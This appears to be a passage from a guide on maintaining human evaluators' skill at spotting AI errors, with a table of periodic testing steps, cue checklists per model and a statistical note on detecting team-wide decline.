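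Researchers can test a way of assisting evaluators on questions that are too hard for the evaluators but not for specialists, who withhold the answers until the end. If evaluators still can't recognise the AI's errors with this help, the method isn't ready for harder questions. If they can, there is some reason to use it on questions that are too hard even for the specialists, but nobody can directly confirm that it works there.

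### A maintenance procedure

The steps below are for evaluators who already have the basic skills. The procedure as a whole is untested, but there is some evidence for its components.

| Step | When | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Add cases from current systems and keep some old ones for comparison | Every three months and after a major model release | Corrections on labelled cases helped lay people in short trials; the schedule is untested |
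| Test everyone on new cases, once without AI and once with it | Every three months | Researchers have measured performance this way; it is unknown whether regular tests preserve skill |
| Do some ordinary work with the AI switched off | Every week | Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for doctors; untested |
| Record a verdict before seeing the AI's | On a random share of cases | Untested as a way of preserving skill |
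| Include known AI errors in the assisted test | Every three months | Shi and colleagues measured how people did when the AI was wrong; practice on such errors is untested |
| Retire cues that no longer separate faulty cases from sound ones | After each test | Untested as a procedure |
| Repeat saved attacks after a repair | After each repair or update | Practitioners told Park and colleagues they wanted this; its effect on skill is untested |

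The team should record how often each cue appears in faulty and in sound output from each system. If a cue fails on a new model, the team should take it off the checklist for that model and have trainees practise without it. The cue should stay on the checklists for older models where it still works, since people may go on using those models for years.

The team also needs to record which version of the chatbot it tested and which version of the assistant it used. Otherwise a change in the assistant could look like a change in the chatbot or in the testers.

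A single unaided test is too imprecise to judge one person, but it can help a manager notice a substantial decline across a team. If 12 testers each judge 20 faulty and 20 sound answers, the 95% range around a change in their average d′ is about plus or minus 0.36. If scores fall only on output from a new model, the testers probably need new cues or methods. If scores fall on both old and new systems, but only when testers work without AI assistance, more practice without it is a sensible first remedy. The manager could try the remedy on a randomly chosen half of the team first and compare the two halves at the next test.
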